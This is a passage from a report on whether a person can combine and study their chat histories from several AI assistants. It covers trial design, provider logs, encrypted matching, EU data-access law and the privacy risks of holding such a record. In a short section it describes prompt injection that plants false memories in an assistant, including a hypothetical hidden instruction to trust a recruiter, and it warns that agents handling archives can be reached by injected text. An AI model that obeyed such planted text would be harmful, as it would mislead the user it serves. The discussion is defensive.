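Carry-over can also make a large effect look small. Suppose memory adds 5 points in every week it is on, and 80% of the person's view persists from week to week. Leaving memory on for all twelve weeks would raise their final rating by about 23 points. The randomised trial would, on average, find a difference of only about 4, because most of the influence from the weeks before would persist into the weeks with memory off.

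The usual remedy is a washout, a gap between treatments that lets the first one wear off. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) notes that washouts make a trial longer. The person could instead use longer blocks and ignore the ratings from the start of each one. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, developed a test along these lines for comparing a treatment that is always on with one that is always off. They warn that the ordinary test can give too many false positives for that comparison.

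Longer blocks leave fewer possible assignments. Six two-week blocks, three of them with memory on, can be arranged in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Four three-week blocks, two of them with memory on, can be arranged in only 6 ways, which raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.17. To keep 924 possible assignments with two-week blocks, the person would need 24 weeks.

Statistical models can estimate carry-over instead. *Analysis of N-of-1 trials using Bayesian distributed lag model with autocorrelated errors* (Liao, Qian and colleagues, 2021) does this for light therapy and depressive symptoms in cancer survivors. The method suits trials with many measurements, so a dozen Sunday ratings would probably not be enough.

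AI memory adds another carry-over problem. If A keeps its stored memories while the setting is off, it will have much more information about the person in week twelve than in week two, so the "memory on" condition changes during the trial. The trial also ends if the person resigns in week eight, so this method suits recurring outcomes, such as how confident they feel after each conversation, better than one-time decisions.

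### Which questions need which evidence

| What the person has | Questions it could answer |
|---|---|
| The record alone | Which assistant first suggested resigning? How often did each encourage it? Did the person already favour it in their first message? |
| The record, weekly ratings and a diary of events | When did the person's view change? Had it already changed before a particular reply? Did something happen offline that week? |
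| The record, ratings and random assignment | Did A's memory affect the ratings during the trial? Does showing B an answer from A change B's advice? |

Even the full set would not show whether the 32 encouraging conversations caused the resignation. The person lived through those twelve weeks only once, and they chose when to ask for advice and what to ask. A trial could show that A's memory affects them now, which would make an earlier influence more plausible but would not prove it.

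The question about B is the easiest to test, because the outcome is B's reply rather than the person's opinion. Before each conversation with B, the person would write their question and then decide at random whether to include A's answer. With B's memory off, one conversation should have little effect on the next.

In the echo example, B encouraged leaving in all six conversations that began with A's text and in three of the six that did not. Even if the person had chosen at random which six began with A's text, 84 of the 924 possible choices would have given the same split, for a p-value of 0.09. With the same proportions in 20 conversations, the p-value would be about 0.016.

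## Could anyone other than the person assemble the same picture?

Several organisations can see a person's conversations with competing AI systems, so someone other than the person could combine them. But it is harder to find anyone else who could do so lawfully, at a reasonable cost and without more intrusion than the person would accept.

### Six requirements

To match what the person could put together, another organisation would need to:

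1. See every provider. In the job example, provider A's log contains only 30 of the 48 conversations.
2. Link the accounts to one person, even if they signed up with different email addresses.
3. See what happened outside the chats, such as a reorganisation at work.
4. Be independent of the companies whose systems it examines.
5. Have a legal basis for collecting and combining the data.
6. Keep the cost and the loss of privacy acceptable.

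### One provider's logs

A provider can follow its own users for months. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in research at Microsoft, studied whether people change how they use an assistant as they gain experience. They analysed 812,650 conversations that 11,905 people had with Bing Copilot between April and September 2024.

Most people's messages became only 6–10% more complex. The change across all users was about three times as large, mainly because newcomers had different habits. Newcomers may have affected the monthly averages from the donated ChatGPT histories in the same way.

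The study measured how people used Copilot, not how it influenced them. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that the logs did not mark anyone's first conversation, so they treated anyone who had not used Copilot in the first three months of 2024 as a new user. They also could not tell whether a person's last recorded conversation was their last. They warn that usage may differ on other platforms and that averages can hide people who change in opposite directions.

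The Copilot study does not discuss whether the same people used other assistants, which could change what the results mean. The heaviest users behaved differently from the start, perhaps because habits form early or because they had already spent a year with ChatGPT. The number of different tasks and subjects people brought to Copilot fell by roughly 10–30% over time. People may have settled into a routine or moved some tasks to a competitor, and Microsoft's logs would look the same in both cases.

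*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying influence. It used AI models to look for three dangers in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude: that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user was handing moral judgements to Claude, or that the user was letting Claude make decisions that depended on the user's own values. Of the three, severe potential to distort beliefs about reality was the most common, appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

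In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the potentially harmful ones received more approval than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A provider could therefore find a pattern in its logs that satisfied users would not report.

However, privacy restrictions prevented Sharma and colleagues from following a user from one conversation to the next, which they say made it hard to judge whether people acted on Claude's advice. Some users did express regret in the same conversation after sending a message Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". If they had told ChatGPT instead, Anthropic's log would have contained the draft but no sign that they sent it or regretted it.

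The Microsoft study shows that a provider can link one user's conversations if its rules allow it, but the provider cannot see that user's conversations with other providers. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and categories so that others could compare providers. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran the same analysis, they would learn which assistant had the highest rate of harmful conversations, but not which of those conversations involved the same person.

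A provider also chooses what to investigate and publish about its own product. *Who's in Charge?* had four authors, two of whom worked at Anthropic. The company deserves credit for publishing results that hardly flatter it, but other providers could withhold similar findings.

### Joining logs without revealing them

Providers could pool their logs in one database, but a single break-in could then expose everything a person had told any of them. Encrypted matching reduces this danger. For example, private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

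In one version, each provider uses the same public formula to turn every customer's email address into a number, then scrambles the number with its own secret key. The providers exchange the scrambled numbers, and each scrambles the other's numbers again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so an address that both providers hold ends up as the same number on both lists.

For example, suppose an address becomes 5, A's key is 3 and B's key is 7. To scramble a number, a provider raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. A turns 5 into 10, and B turns that 10 into 14. In the other order, B turns 5 into 17, and A turns that 17 into 14. The results match, so both providers have this customer. Real systems use enormous numbers so that nobody can work out the keys.

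The providers can then add up information about a shared customer without revealing their own figures. In the job example, the three assistants encouraged resignation in 18, 9 and 5 conversations. Each provider splits its count into three random parts, keeps one and sends the others to its two competitors:

| Provider's count | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 18 | 7 | 25 | −14 |
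| B: 9 | −3 | 4 | 8 |
| C: 5 | 11 | −9 | 3 |
| Total: 32 | 15 | 20 | −3 |

Each provider announces only the total of the parts it holds. Those totals, 15, 20 and −3, add up to 32, although no provider has seen another's count. But A can subtract its own 18 from 32 and learn that the person received encouragement in 14 conversations elsewhere. To protect individuals, the providers would have to release totals only for large groups. Researchers could use those totals, but this person would learn nothing about their own conversations from them.

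The providers could also compare scrambled short runs of words to find text the person copied from A to B, though this would take far more computing than comparing customer lists.

The scheme works only if the accounts share an identifier. If someone signed up to A with a work address, to B with a private one and to C with a phone number, the scrambled values would not match. If each account independently had an 80% chance of using its owner's main email address, the chance that all three of a person's accounts used it would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The person could link the other accounts by telling each provider which ones are theirs, but the scheme would then depend on the person again.

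Competing companies would also have to agree on what counts as encouragement, label their conversations in the same way and accept that the results might embarrass them. In Europe they would need a legal basis, because the scrambled identifiers they use to link someone's accounts would normally still be personal data.

### What regulators and researchers can obtain

The EU's Digital Services Act can force providers to share data with approved researchers, but only if the European Commission has designated their service as a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to receive this status, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The European Commission's list of designated services, updated on 6 November 2026, shows how few others the law reaches:

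| AI service | Position under the researcher provisions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Designated as a search engine; access to ordinary chats is unsettled |
| AI answers in Google Search and Bing | Probably included, because both search engines have designations |
| Grok on X | X has a designation, and a Commission investigation covers Grok |
| Meta AI | No entry of its own, though Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp have entries |
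| Claude, the Gemini and Copilot apps, Character.AI and Replika | No entry |

If assistants A, B and C were ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app, researchers could at best request the 30 conversations with ChatGPT. Even that access is uncertain, because ChatGPT's designation rests on its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission does not seem to have separated ChatGPT's functions. They argue that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet decided this.

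The data that researchers can request seem well suited to studying influence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, and its examples include "individual-level content exposure and engagement histories" and the results of tests in which a company tries a new feature on some of its users. A company cannot refuse simply because the data are commercially sensitive. But the law never defines "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by offering aggregated, anonymised datasets. Such datasets could not be used to follow one person from ChatGPT to another assistant.

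Access is also slow. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and the regulator then has 80 working days (16 weeks) to decide on an application, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The person in the job example took less than 16 weeks to decide.

It is unclear whether anyone has obtained non-public data this way. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a talk in September that regulators had not yet approved any applications. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI summaries. Even if they are right, successful applications must have been very rare.

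Researchers who did get data from several companies would struggle to combine it. According to Bruns, they need a separate application for each platform. The rules let them combine the data with other sources, but a regulator can require them to work inside a secure system that the provider runs, without taking the data out. If two providers each ran such a system, the researchers might never be able to put both sets of records in one place.

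The law is also meant for studying risks to society, including serious harm to mental well-being, and individuals cannot use it to have their own history examined. Researchers can rely on public interest or legitimate interests instead of consent to process personal data, so they might study someone's conversations without asking that person. This is a considerable loss of privacy, even with strong safeguards.

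The Commission can investigate companies itself. According to its list, in January 2025 it sent X a retention order and requested access to X's programming interfaces. These powers are good for examining one company's conduct, but Claude is not on the list, so the Commission could not use them to add Anthropic's half of a conversation that began on ChatGPT.

It might be better to ask volunteers for exports from all their assistants, then use the Digital Services Act to get what OpenAI leaves out of its exports. Weller also recommended combining legal access with donated data. In that design, the volunteers provide the link between their records at different providers.

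### Browsers, operating systems and multi-model services

A browser maker is much better placed to assemble the picture than any AI provider, because all the person's web conversations appear in its software. The BITE extension, which captured conversations from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, shows that capturing them is technically easy. An operating system could add conversations in apps, along with emails, calendar entries and job searches. It would miss activity on other companies' devices, but someone who uses one phone for everything might have almost their whole AI history on it.

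But the main makers of this software are AI providers themselves. Google makes Gemini as well as Chrome and Android, and Microsoft makes Copilot as well as Windows. If either company collected everyone's conversations with competing assistants, it could use them to improve its own. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to get consent before they combine personal data from a designated service, such as Chrome or Windows, with data from their other services.

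Keeping the data on the device would remove much of this difficulty. Recall, an optional Windows feature that Microsoft released in 2025, saves searchable snapshots of the screen on the user's computer. A similar system could capture conversations with any assistant without sending them to the system's maker. But if the record stays on the person's device and under their control, it is a user-held record, regardless of who wrote the software.

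Advertising and analytics companies may also be able to see a person's use of several assistants, if their tracking code runs on more than one chatbot's website. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examines how far 20 chatbot sites, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, expose users' identities and chat content to such tracking. These companies would have little claim to independence or to the person's trust, so their tracking is a privacy problem and they would be a poor choice to keep the record.

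The clearest counterexamples to the strict claim are multi-model services such as Poe and OpenRouter, which offer models from many companies through one account. If the person in the job example had held all 48 conversations through such a service, the service could already have the joined record, with the accounts linked and the order of events intact. The person would have chosen the service and agreed to its terms, so the legal basis would be fairly simple.

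But the record would lack any conversations the person had in the ChatGPT app on their phone, and it would include the reorganisation at work only if they mentioned it. The service also earns money from the models it would be examining, although it may have less reason than OpenAI to hide a problem with one of OpenAI's models.

### Employers and schools

An employer can install monitoring software on its laptops and record employees' use of every AI assistant on them. The employer is usually independent of the AI companies and also has work emails and calendars. A school could do much the same with the devices it lends to pupils. Neither would normally see conversations on a personal phone, where people are more likely to discuss their health or relationships.

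The job example shows why an employer is a poor choice even when it can see everything. Someone deciding whether to resign would hardly want their manager to read 48 conversations about it. If they knew about the monitoring, they would probably have those conversations elsewhere, so the employer's record would be misleading as well as intrusive.

The legal basis is weak too. European regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely, because refusing could harm their position at work. An employer may have good reason to check whether staff are pasting customers' data into a chatbot, but that would not justify studying how the chatbot affects employees' private decisions. Schools have a stronger duty to protect children and could reasonably look for signs of danger on school devices, but this is much narrower than assembling a child's whole AI history.

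### Research panels

Members of a research panel agree to let researchers record their browsing or screens. The recordings can cover competing assistants, and researchers don't need the providers' help to make them.

Comscore, a company that measures internet audiences, runs a large browsing panel in the United States. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used the panel's desktop records to follow the same households across ChatGPT, search engines and other websites from October 2024 to July 2025. The analysis of conventional search covered 45,386 households. The researchers could reconstruct when ChatGPT conversations took place and whether the user had signed in from the technical requests that browsers sent to ChatGPT.

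These records can show that someone used ChatGPT on Tuesday and visited a job site on Wednesday, but they consist of web addresses and page requests, so they do not show what ChatGPT said. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which used Comscore data from 2021 to 2024, points out that the panel has the major advantage of covering browsing before and after a household starts using AI. But the panel follows households rather than individuals. If one partner asks ChatGPT about resigning and the other searches for a new sofa, both activities appear in the same record.

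Screen recording captures the words in a person's chats. For *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (2026), researchers at Stanford installed software on people's phones that took a screenshot every five seconds while the phone was in use. Over a year, 145 people contributed 111,270,108 screenshots, about 767,000 each, or roughly three hours of phone use a day. Participants also reported symptoms of anxiety and depression about every two weeks, which gave the researchers repeated measurements of feelings that chat exports lack.

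The study was about emotional content on screens in general, but the same method could record conversations with any assistant on the phone. It could also capture AI summaries in search results and a message from a friend about leaving a job. Screenshots taken every five seconds might miss part of a long reply that someone scrolled through quickly, and the software would not record laptop use or in-person conversations.

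AI can turn 111 million screenshots, far too many for anyone to read, into a usable log. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) did this for 20 people, using 1.9 million screenshots from four weeks in 2021. The software produced 359,219 descriptions of what the users were doing, each covering about 15 seconds. These did not always agree with human descriptions. The screenshots also predate ChatGPT, so the study does not show how accurately the software would reconstruct a conversation with a chatbot.

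Screenshots are very intrusive because they can contain bank balances, photographs and messages from people who never joined the study. The 20-person analysis needed ethics approval and had to be done on secure servers. Better tools could reduce the other burdens. *GESIS Surf* (2026), for example, describes open-source software for long-term browsing panels that is meant to protect participants' privacy. Even so, only some people will agree to join a panel, and no one can join retrospectively to understand a decision they made last spring.

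### How the candidates compare

| Who would join the record | Sees every provider | Links accounts to one person | Sees events outside the chats | Independent of AI companies | Legal basis | Cost and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | No | Its own accounts only | If the user mentions them | No | Often, for its own logs | Cheap, but users may object |
| Providers with encrypted matching | If all take part | With a shared identifier | If the user mentions them | No | Probably needs consent | Complex; safest for group totals |
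| Researchers using EU law | No | Difficult | Very little | Yes | Yes, to study risks to society | Slow, and possible without consent |
| Browser or operating system maker | On its own software | Usually | Much of what happens online | Often not | Consent | Cheap, but very intrusive unless data stay on the device |
| Multi-model service | Only the models it offers | Yes, within the service | If the user mentions them | Partly | Its agreement with the user | Low extra cost |
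| Employer or school | On its own devices | Usually | Work or school activity | Usually | Narrow | Poor for private matters |
| Browsing panel | Visits, but usually no replies | Often only a household | Other browsing | Usually | Consent | Moderate |
| Screen panel | On recorded devices | Yes | Online activity and survey answers | Usually | Consent | Costly and very intrusive |
| The person | Every service they know they used | Yes | Yes, as far as they notice | Yes | Access rights in many places | Takes effort and carries risks |

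### Is the person the only practical place?

The best argument for the claim is that the person took part in every conversation. They know that their work account with A and their private account with B belong to the same person, which encrypted matching cannot establish by itself. They also know that their friend resigned in week six. They can open all three accounts without the companies' cooperation with one another, and in Europe they can lawfully request their data from each. The 300 people who donated ChatGPT histories to Karnam and colleagues show that ordinary users can obtain at least one part of the record. No other candidate in the table does reasonably well on all six requirements.

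One good argument against the claim that only the person could assemble the record is that device makers, multi-model services and panels that capture people's screens can also join conversations from several providers. This disproves the strict version of the claim. The weaker version, that nobody else could do so in practice, also has exceptions, because some people already use one service for many models, and 145 people agreed to have screenshots taken for a year.

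The other is that researchers do not need joined personal histories to find out whether AI systems influence people. Suppose they randomly assign volunteers to use assistant A, assistant B, both or neither for a month, then ask everyone to rate from 0 to 100 how inclined they are to change jobs. The average ratings might be:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 40 | 43 |
| With A | 44 | 51 |

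Suppose assistant A alone adds 4 points, assistant B alone adds 3, and using both adds 11. Their separate effects total 7, so the other 4 points come from the combination. The researchers would have measured cross-system influence without reading any transcripts, though some volunteers might secretly use an assistant they had agreed to avoid. An experiment like this would probably be more useful than thousands of personal archives to a government deciding whether to regulate AI systems.

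But the person in the job example could not learn from an average of 11 points which assistant first suggested resigning, or that B was repeating A's advice. To find that out, someone has to put the text of that person's conversations together in order. The organisations that could do this acceptably all need the person's permission, and often their help identifying accounts or keeping the recording software running.

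The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. When someone's conversations are spread across separate accounts and devices, nobody else has a practical and acceptable way to assemble the full record without that person's cooperation. The person could let a researcher, a clinician or a company they trust store or analyse the record, as long as they can decide who does it and withdraw their permission.

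## What risks and burdens fall on the person who holds the record?

Someone who combines their chat histories has to protect the combined record, because a thief, a court or a jealous partner could get all of it from one place. The holder also has to keep the record up to date and find someone to read it.

### Theft

No theft of a combined record seems to have become public, probably because so few people have one. Leaks of ordinary chat data suggest what a thief might find. In December 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private files through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025, researchers found that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by accident. Some of these conversations contained passport numbers or medical records.

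Combining the histories in one archive makes it much more likely that a thief gets all of them. Suppose each of three accounts has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that all three accounts are broken into in the same year is one in a million. If the combined archive is just as easy to break into as one account, the chance that everything is stolen is 1% a year. The original accounts still exist, so the archive adds to their risks.

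Encryption is the best protection. A thief who steals a laptop can't read an encrypted archive on it if the password is strong. But malware could read the archive while its owner has it open, and an owner who forgets the password may lose the record for good. The original ZIP files are easy to overlook, so they may sit unencrypted in a downloads folder for years, and backup software may copy them to the cloud.

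### Courts and police

In November 2025 FBI agents searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. The items they seized included about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, in which he had outlined possible defence arguments. His lawyers tried to keep these documents from the prosecutors, but Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that they could not.

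The lawyers relied on attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit or trial. Rakoff held that privilege did not apply to the documents because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties. Giving the documents to Heppner's lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not his lawyers' work product either, because Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative. If the lawyers had told him to use Claude, the answer might have been different.

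Other American courts have been more protective of work product. On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal court in Michigan ruled for a plaintiff representing herself. It reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an opponent, according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. A Texas judge later took the same view after privately reading ChatGPT conversations that a plaintiff had withheld, according to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker also counts a New York state ruling as protective.

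| Case (2026) | Court | Were the AI materials protected? |
|---|---|---|
| United States v. Heppner | Federal, New York | No |
| Warner v. Gilbarco | Federal, Michigan | Yes |
| Morgan v. V2X | Federal, Colorado | Yes, but the plaintiff had to name the AI platform he used |
| Tate v. Legacy Automotive Capital | Texas Business Court | Mostly |
| Assini v. Hayward | New York state | Yes |

The National Law Review argues that Heppner is broader than its facts require, since courts do not ask whether using Gmail to reach a lawyer defeats privilege. This is a fair criticism of the reasoning about privacy policies, but it does not affect the simpler point that Claude is not a lawyer. Even the Texas protection does not cover material from the other side that a party puts into a chatbot.

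None of these protections would help much with an ordinary record of AI use. The person in the job example was not preparing for a lawsuit. If they resigned and then sued their employer for driving them out, the employer could ask for all 48 conversations and use them to argue that the person had been wanting to leave for weeks.

A court could demand a person's conversations from the providers even without a combined record, but the record lets an opponent make one demand instead of three. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's finding that a growing number of Americans have had private chats become public in court. The record may also contain chats that the person deleted from their accounts, and the weekly ratings and diary that a study of influence needs, which no provider has.

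Encryption is a weaker defence against legal demands. British police can legally require a person to hand over a key, and American courts disagree about when the constitution protects a person from being forced to reveal a password. Deleting the record once a lawsuit seems likely can count as destroying evidence. The best precautions are to decide in advance how long to keep each kind of entry, and to ask a lawyer before discussing a legal dispute with any AI assistant.

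A good record can occasionally help its owner in court. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) covers a case in which nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts an expert witness's team used to select documents, and the judge ruled that those prompts were part of the basis for the expert's opinions.

### Partners, employers and border guards

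A violent partner may be more dangerous than a thief, because they may know the owner's password or force the owner to reveal it. People who are being abused ask chatbots about restraining orders, shelters and custody, according to Tech Policy Press' *For Survivors Using Chatbots, Delete Doesn't Always Mean Deleted*. A partner who found those questions in the record could learn that the person planned to leave, and perhaps where they planned to go.

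For someone in this position, the usual advice to build a complete record is harmful. A browser extension that saves conversations before the person deletes them would defeat the purpose of deleting them. The safest choice is to keep no record of these conversations, or to keep it somewhere the partner cannot reach, such as with an advocate at a support organisation. The person's own record will then lack conversations in which an assistant's advice may have mattered a great deal, but their safety is more important.

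Employers are easier to guard against, because keeping the archive off work devices and accounts removes most of the risk. However, conversations from an employer's account may still belong to the employer.

Storing the archive locally can be a disadvantage at a border. American border officers can search a traveller's phone without a warrant, but in 2018 Customs and Border Protection directed them not to open data stored only online. Under that rule, officers could read an archive saved on the phone but not the same chats in an online account. A traveller can avoid this risk by leaving the archive at home.

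The consequences may be much worse in a war zone. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) warns that a readable chat history on a phone could become a liability at a checkpoint, and calls an exported profile "a portable dossier". The writer, Lena Slachmuijlder, works on digital peacebuilding at Search for Common Ground, whose AI assistant for young peacebuilders keeps nothing after a session ends.

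### Other people in the conversations

The record also exposes people who never agreed to be in it. If the person told an AI assistant that a friend at work was secretly looking for another job, anyone who gets the record can learn that. The friend may not know the record exists.

The best safeguard is to replace names before sharing any of the record. Software can change a friend's name to "Friend 1" throughout the file and store the list of real names separately. A reader can still follow the order of events and see, for example, that Friend 1 comes up before each conversation about resigning. But a manager who knows that only two people on the team are close could still identify the friend, and replacing names doesn't hide people who are identified by relationship, such as "my sister".

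### False and hostile entries

An AI's memory of a user can be wrong, and importing it into another assistant spreads the mistake. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, give the example of someone with a gluten allergy who asks an assistant to recommend a bakery for a friend. The assistant might conclude that the user no longer has the allergy and recommend food accordingly.

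Attackers can also plant entries. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document or web page could insert false memories into ChatGPT, including that the user was 102 years old. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text it reads as an instruction. A less conspicuous entry could do more harm. For example, a recruiter's web page might contain hidden instructions for the assistant to remember that the user trusts that recruiter. If the assistant saves this and the user exports a summary, the next assistant could start recommending the recruiter.

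Agents that handle archives are exposed to the same attack. The Data Transfer Initiative has considered letting AI agents copy personal data between services, but warns that prompt injection could make them mishandle it. One of its affiliates, Fabric, has a tool that runs on the user's device and turns a full ChatGPT history into background information for agents. The Data Transfer Initiative calls this safe because the agent never enters the user's main accounts. That protects the accounts, but a hostile instruction in the history can still reach the agent. If the agent runs on a company's model, that company also receives the text.

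The person's best defence is to check each memory against the transcripts before importing it, and to leave out any they cannot trace to something they said. This would catch the recruiter entry if nothing like it appeared in the transcript. It would be less useful for the allergy, because the person did ask about cake. Loomba and Leong note that European and Californian laws give people a right to correct personal data, but a person may have to make several requests, because correcting one provider's copy leaves the others unchanged.

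### Why the most useful record is the most dangerous

A record that could reveal manipulation also contains the information someone would need to manipulate its owner. In the job example, the record might show that the person ignored arguments about salary, responded to ones about wasted years, and asked for a second opinion after every cautious reply. These details could help a researcher work out how the assistants affected the person, but they could also help a recruiter write that person a very persuasive email.

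This risk grows as the evidence in the record improves. If the person has run the memory trial described earlier and found an effect, the archive contains a tested method of persuading them. A list of preferences for personalisation, such as a vegetarian diet, reveals much less about how to change their mind.

Removing names and addresses from prompts does not stop a provider from inferring personal characteristics. In *PROMPTPET*, Yang and Iqbal (2026) tested what a provider could infer from prompts without such identifiers, using the advertising industry's standard list of interests and characteristics. Each prompt still revealed an average of 1.93 items on the list. In one of their examples, someone asks for a therapist after a diagnosis of depression. Software can remove the person's age and town, but the request still suggests a mental health problem.

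The owner can reduce the danger by releasing answers to questions about the record instead of its text, as openPDS does. The owner can also keep the ratings and diary in a separate encrypted file, so that someone who steals the transcripts does not learn which arguments worked. But a clinician who wants to understand what happened will probably need the text, and the owner then has to trust the clinician.

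### Tools for filtering a history

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights nonprofit, has built an open-source tool called Selective Memory for people who want to move only part of their history. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the person's own device and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, finances or location. The person then decides which ones to keep, redacts passages and saves a clean file for the new service.

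It finds sensitive conversations with simple keyword and pattern rules. These rules are easy to inspect and do not require sending anything to an AI company, but they cannot understand context. For example, a rule that looked for "depression" would flag homework about the Great Depression and miss a message that said "I can't see the point of getting up".

What counts as sensitive also depends on where the person lives. Slachmuijlder points out that in places like Goma or Aleppo, information about a person's ethnicity, religion or past protests can be as dangerous as a medical record. Because the code is open, local groups could add their own rules, but a published list of dangerous words could also help someone searching phones at a checkpoint.

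CDT designed Selective Memory for switching assistants. The tool's output may lack the most sensitive conversations, so it would be a poor archive for studying influence. Someone who wants to switch assistants and also study influence should keep the full file encrypted and use the tool only on copies they plan to share.

AI Paper Trail, a free tool from the privacy company Proton, shows people what a reader could infer from their chat history. In *AI Paper Trail shows the privacy cost of talking to AI*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the tool analysed the 200 most recent prompts in a ChatGPT account and identified 47 data points. It gave the account an exposure score of 58 out of 100 and estimated its advertising value at $185. Many of the questions it drew on had not seemed sensitive, but together they produced a detailed profile.

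To get this report, the user has to upload the export to Proton and trust its statement that it deletes the data after the analysis. Pogorelec notes that the inferences may be wrong. For example, someone who researches a city does not necessarily live there. Proton sells its own AI assistant, Lumo, so it benefits if people become uneasy about ChatGPT.

Researchers can study a person's records without having the person upload all of them. *Privacy preserving local analysis of digital trace data* (2021) introduced PORT, software that processes a person's downloaded data on their own computer. It then asks whether they agree to share the selected results, and the researchers never receive the rest. A program that counted an AI's encouraging replies this way would have to recognise encouragement, which is harder than extracting dates or locations.

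Another option is to hide personal details before they ever reach a provider. PROMPTPET, the system that Yang and Iqbal describe, sits between the user and the chatbot and rewrites prompts on the user's device. It can delete a detail, make it vaguer, replace it or add false information. Suppose a nurse in Leeds asks how to resign:

| Method | What the chatbot might receive |
|---|---|
| Deletion | A question about resigning, with no job or city |
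| Generalisation | A question from a health worker in northern England |
| Replacement | A question from a teacher in Bristol |
| Added noise | The nurse's real question, with unrelated details about other jobs and cities |

When the software adds noise, it also removes the irrelevant parts of the reply before the user reads it. In tests, this method gave 45.3% more privacy than deletion and generalisation. But the tests used single prompts and did not cover a provider that compares an account's prompts over months and notices contradictions.

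Rewriting also complicates a study of influence. The provider's export would mention the teacher from Bristol, and perhaps include paragraphs of advice that the nurse never saw. To keep an accurate record, the nurse's device would have to save the original question, the version it sent and the reply it displayed.

### Vetting the companies that receive the data

If the person sends the record to a company, filters and local encryption no longer protect the company's copy. One safeguard is the Data Transfer Initiative's registry of vetted companies. *Announcing DTI’s Data Trust Registry* (2025) explains that reviewers consider whether a company is who it claims to be, which jurisdiction it is in, how it secures data, what it tells users and how users authorise the transfer. Chat histories clearly belong in the second of the registry's two levels, which is for companies that want to handle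 more sensitive data and requires a security audit by an outside firm.

The registry also spares companies from repeating the process for each platform, which can take a start-up a couple of years. More than ten companies had joined by April 2026, and Meta was using the results to decide who could connect to its data export interfaces, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *DTI's Data Trust Registry is now post-pilot* (2026). Meta is a founding member of the initiative, so the registry is not wholly independent of the platforms.

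Vetting is good at keeping out impostors and careless companies, but it is less useful against a legitimate company that persuades the user to share a history and then uses it to sell them things. A security audit can show that outsiders cannot easily steal the data, but not that the company will interpret it fairly.

### Would people do the work?

There is little evidence on how many people would maintain such a record. None of the main AI providers appears to publish how many users download their histories, and there seem to be no reliable figures on how many people use their legal right to move AI data. Borem and Dusseault (2026) argue in *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* that poor usability, incompatible services and a lack of trust between companies have together left people with few good ways to transfer data.

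The best available clue to the burden of assembling a record comes from Cheng and colleagues' donation study, which 37% of those who qualified completed. They had to upload only one history, and they had already agreed to take part in research. Someone building a combined record needs several histories and has no researcher to send reminders. Earlier personal data stores also attracted few regular users.

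Reading a record takes far more time than collecting it. If each export request takes ten minutes, monthly requests to three providers add up to six hours a year. Allan Brooks's ChatGPT history, at about 1.1 million words, would take him about 73 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Filtering with Selective Memory is also slow because people must install Python and review conversations one by one. At 20 seconds each, 2,000 conversations would take 11 hours.

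The Data Transfer Initiative itself says that portability "isn’t something that normal users care about for its own sake". So a record may need to come with something people already want, such as a searchable history. Some people may start one after a shock makes them want to know how they came to make a decision. By then, they can't recover deleted chats or rate how they felt at the time.

The people who most need to check their record may be the least likely to do so. Brooks would have had little reason to search his history for signs of delusion during the weeks he believed in his mathematical discovery. This is a serious objection to relying on individuals to detect harmful influence.

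### Who would read the record?

The owner knows the context best but is not a neutral reader of the record. Whether they regret a decision, such as resigning from a job, may affect whether they see an AI's friendly replies as manipulation or good advice. Charts like those Cheng and colleagues used can at least correct the owner's mistaken impressions of how they used AI.

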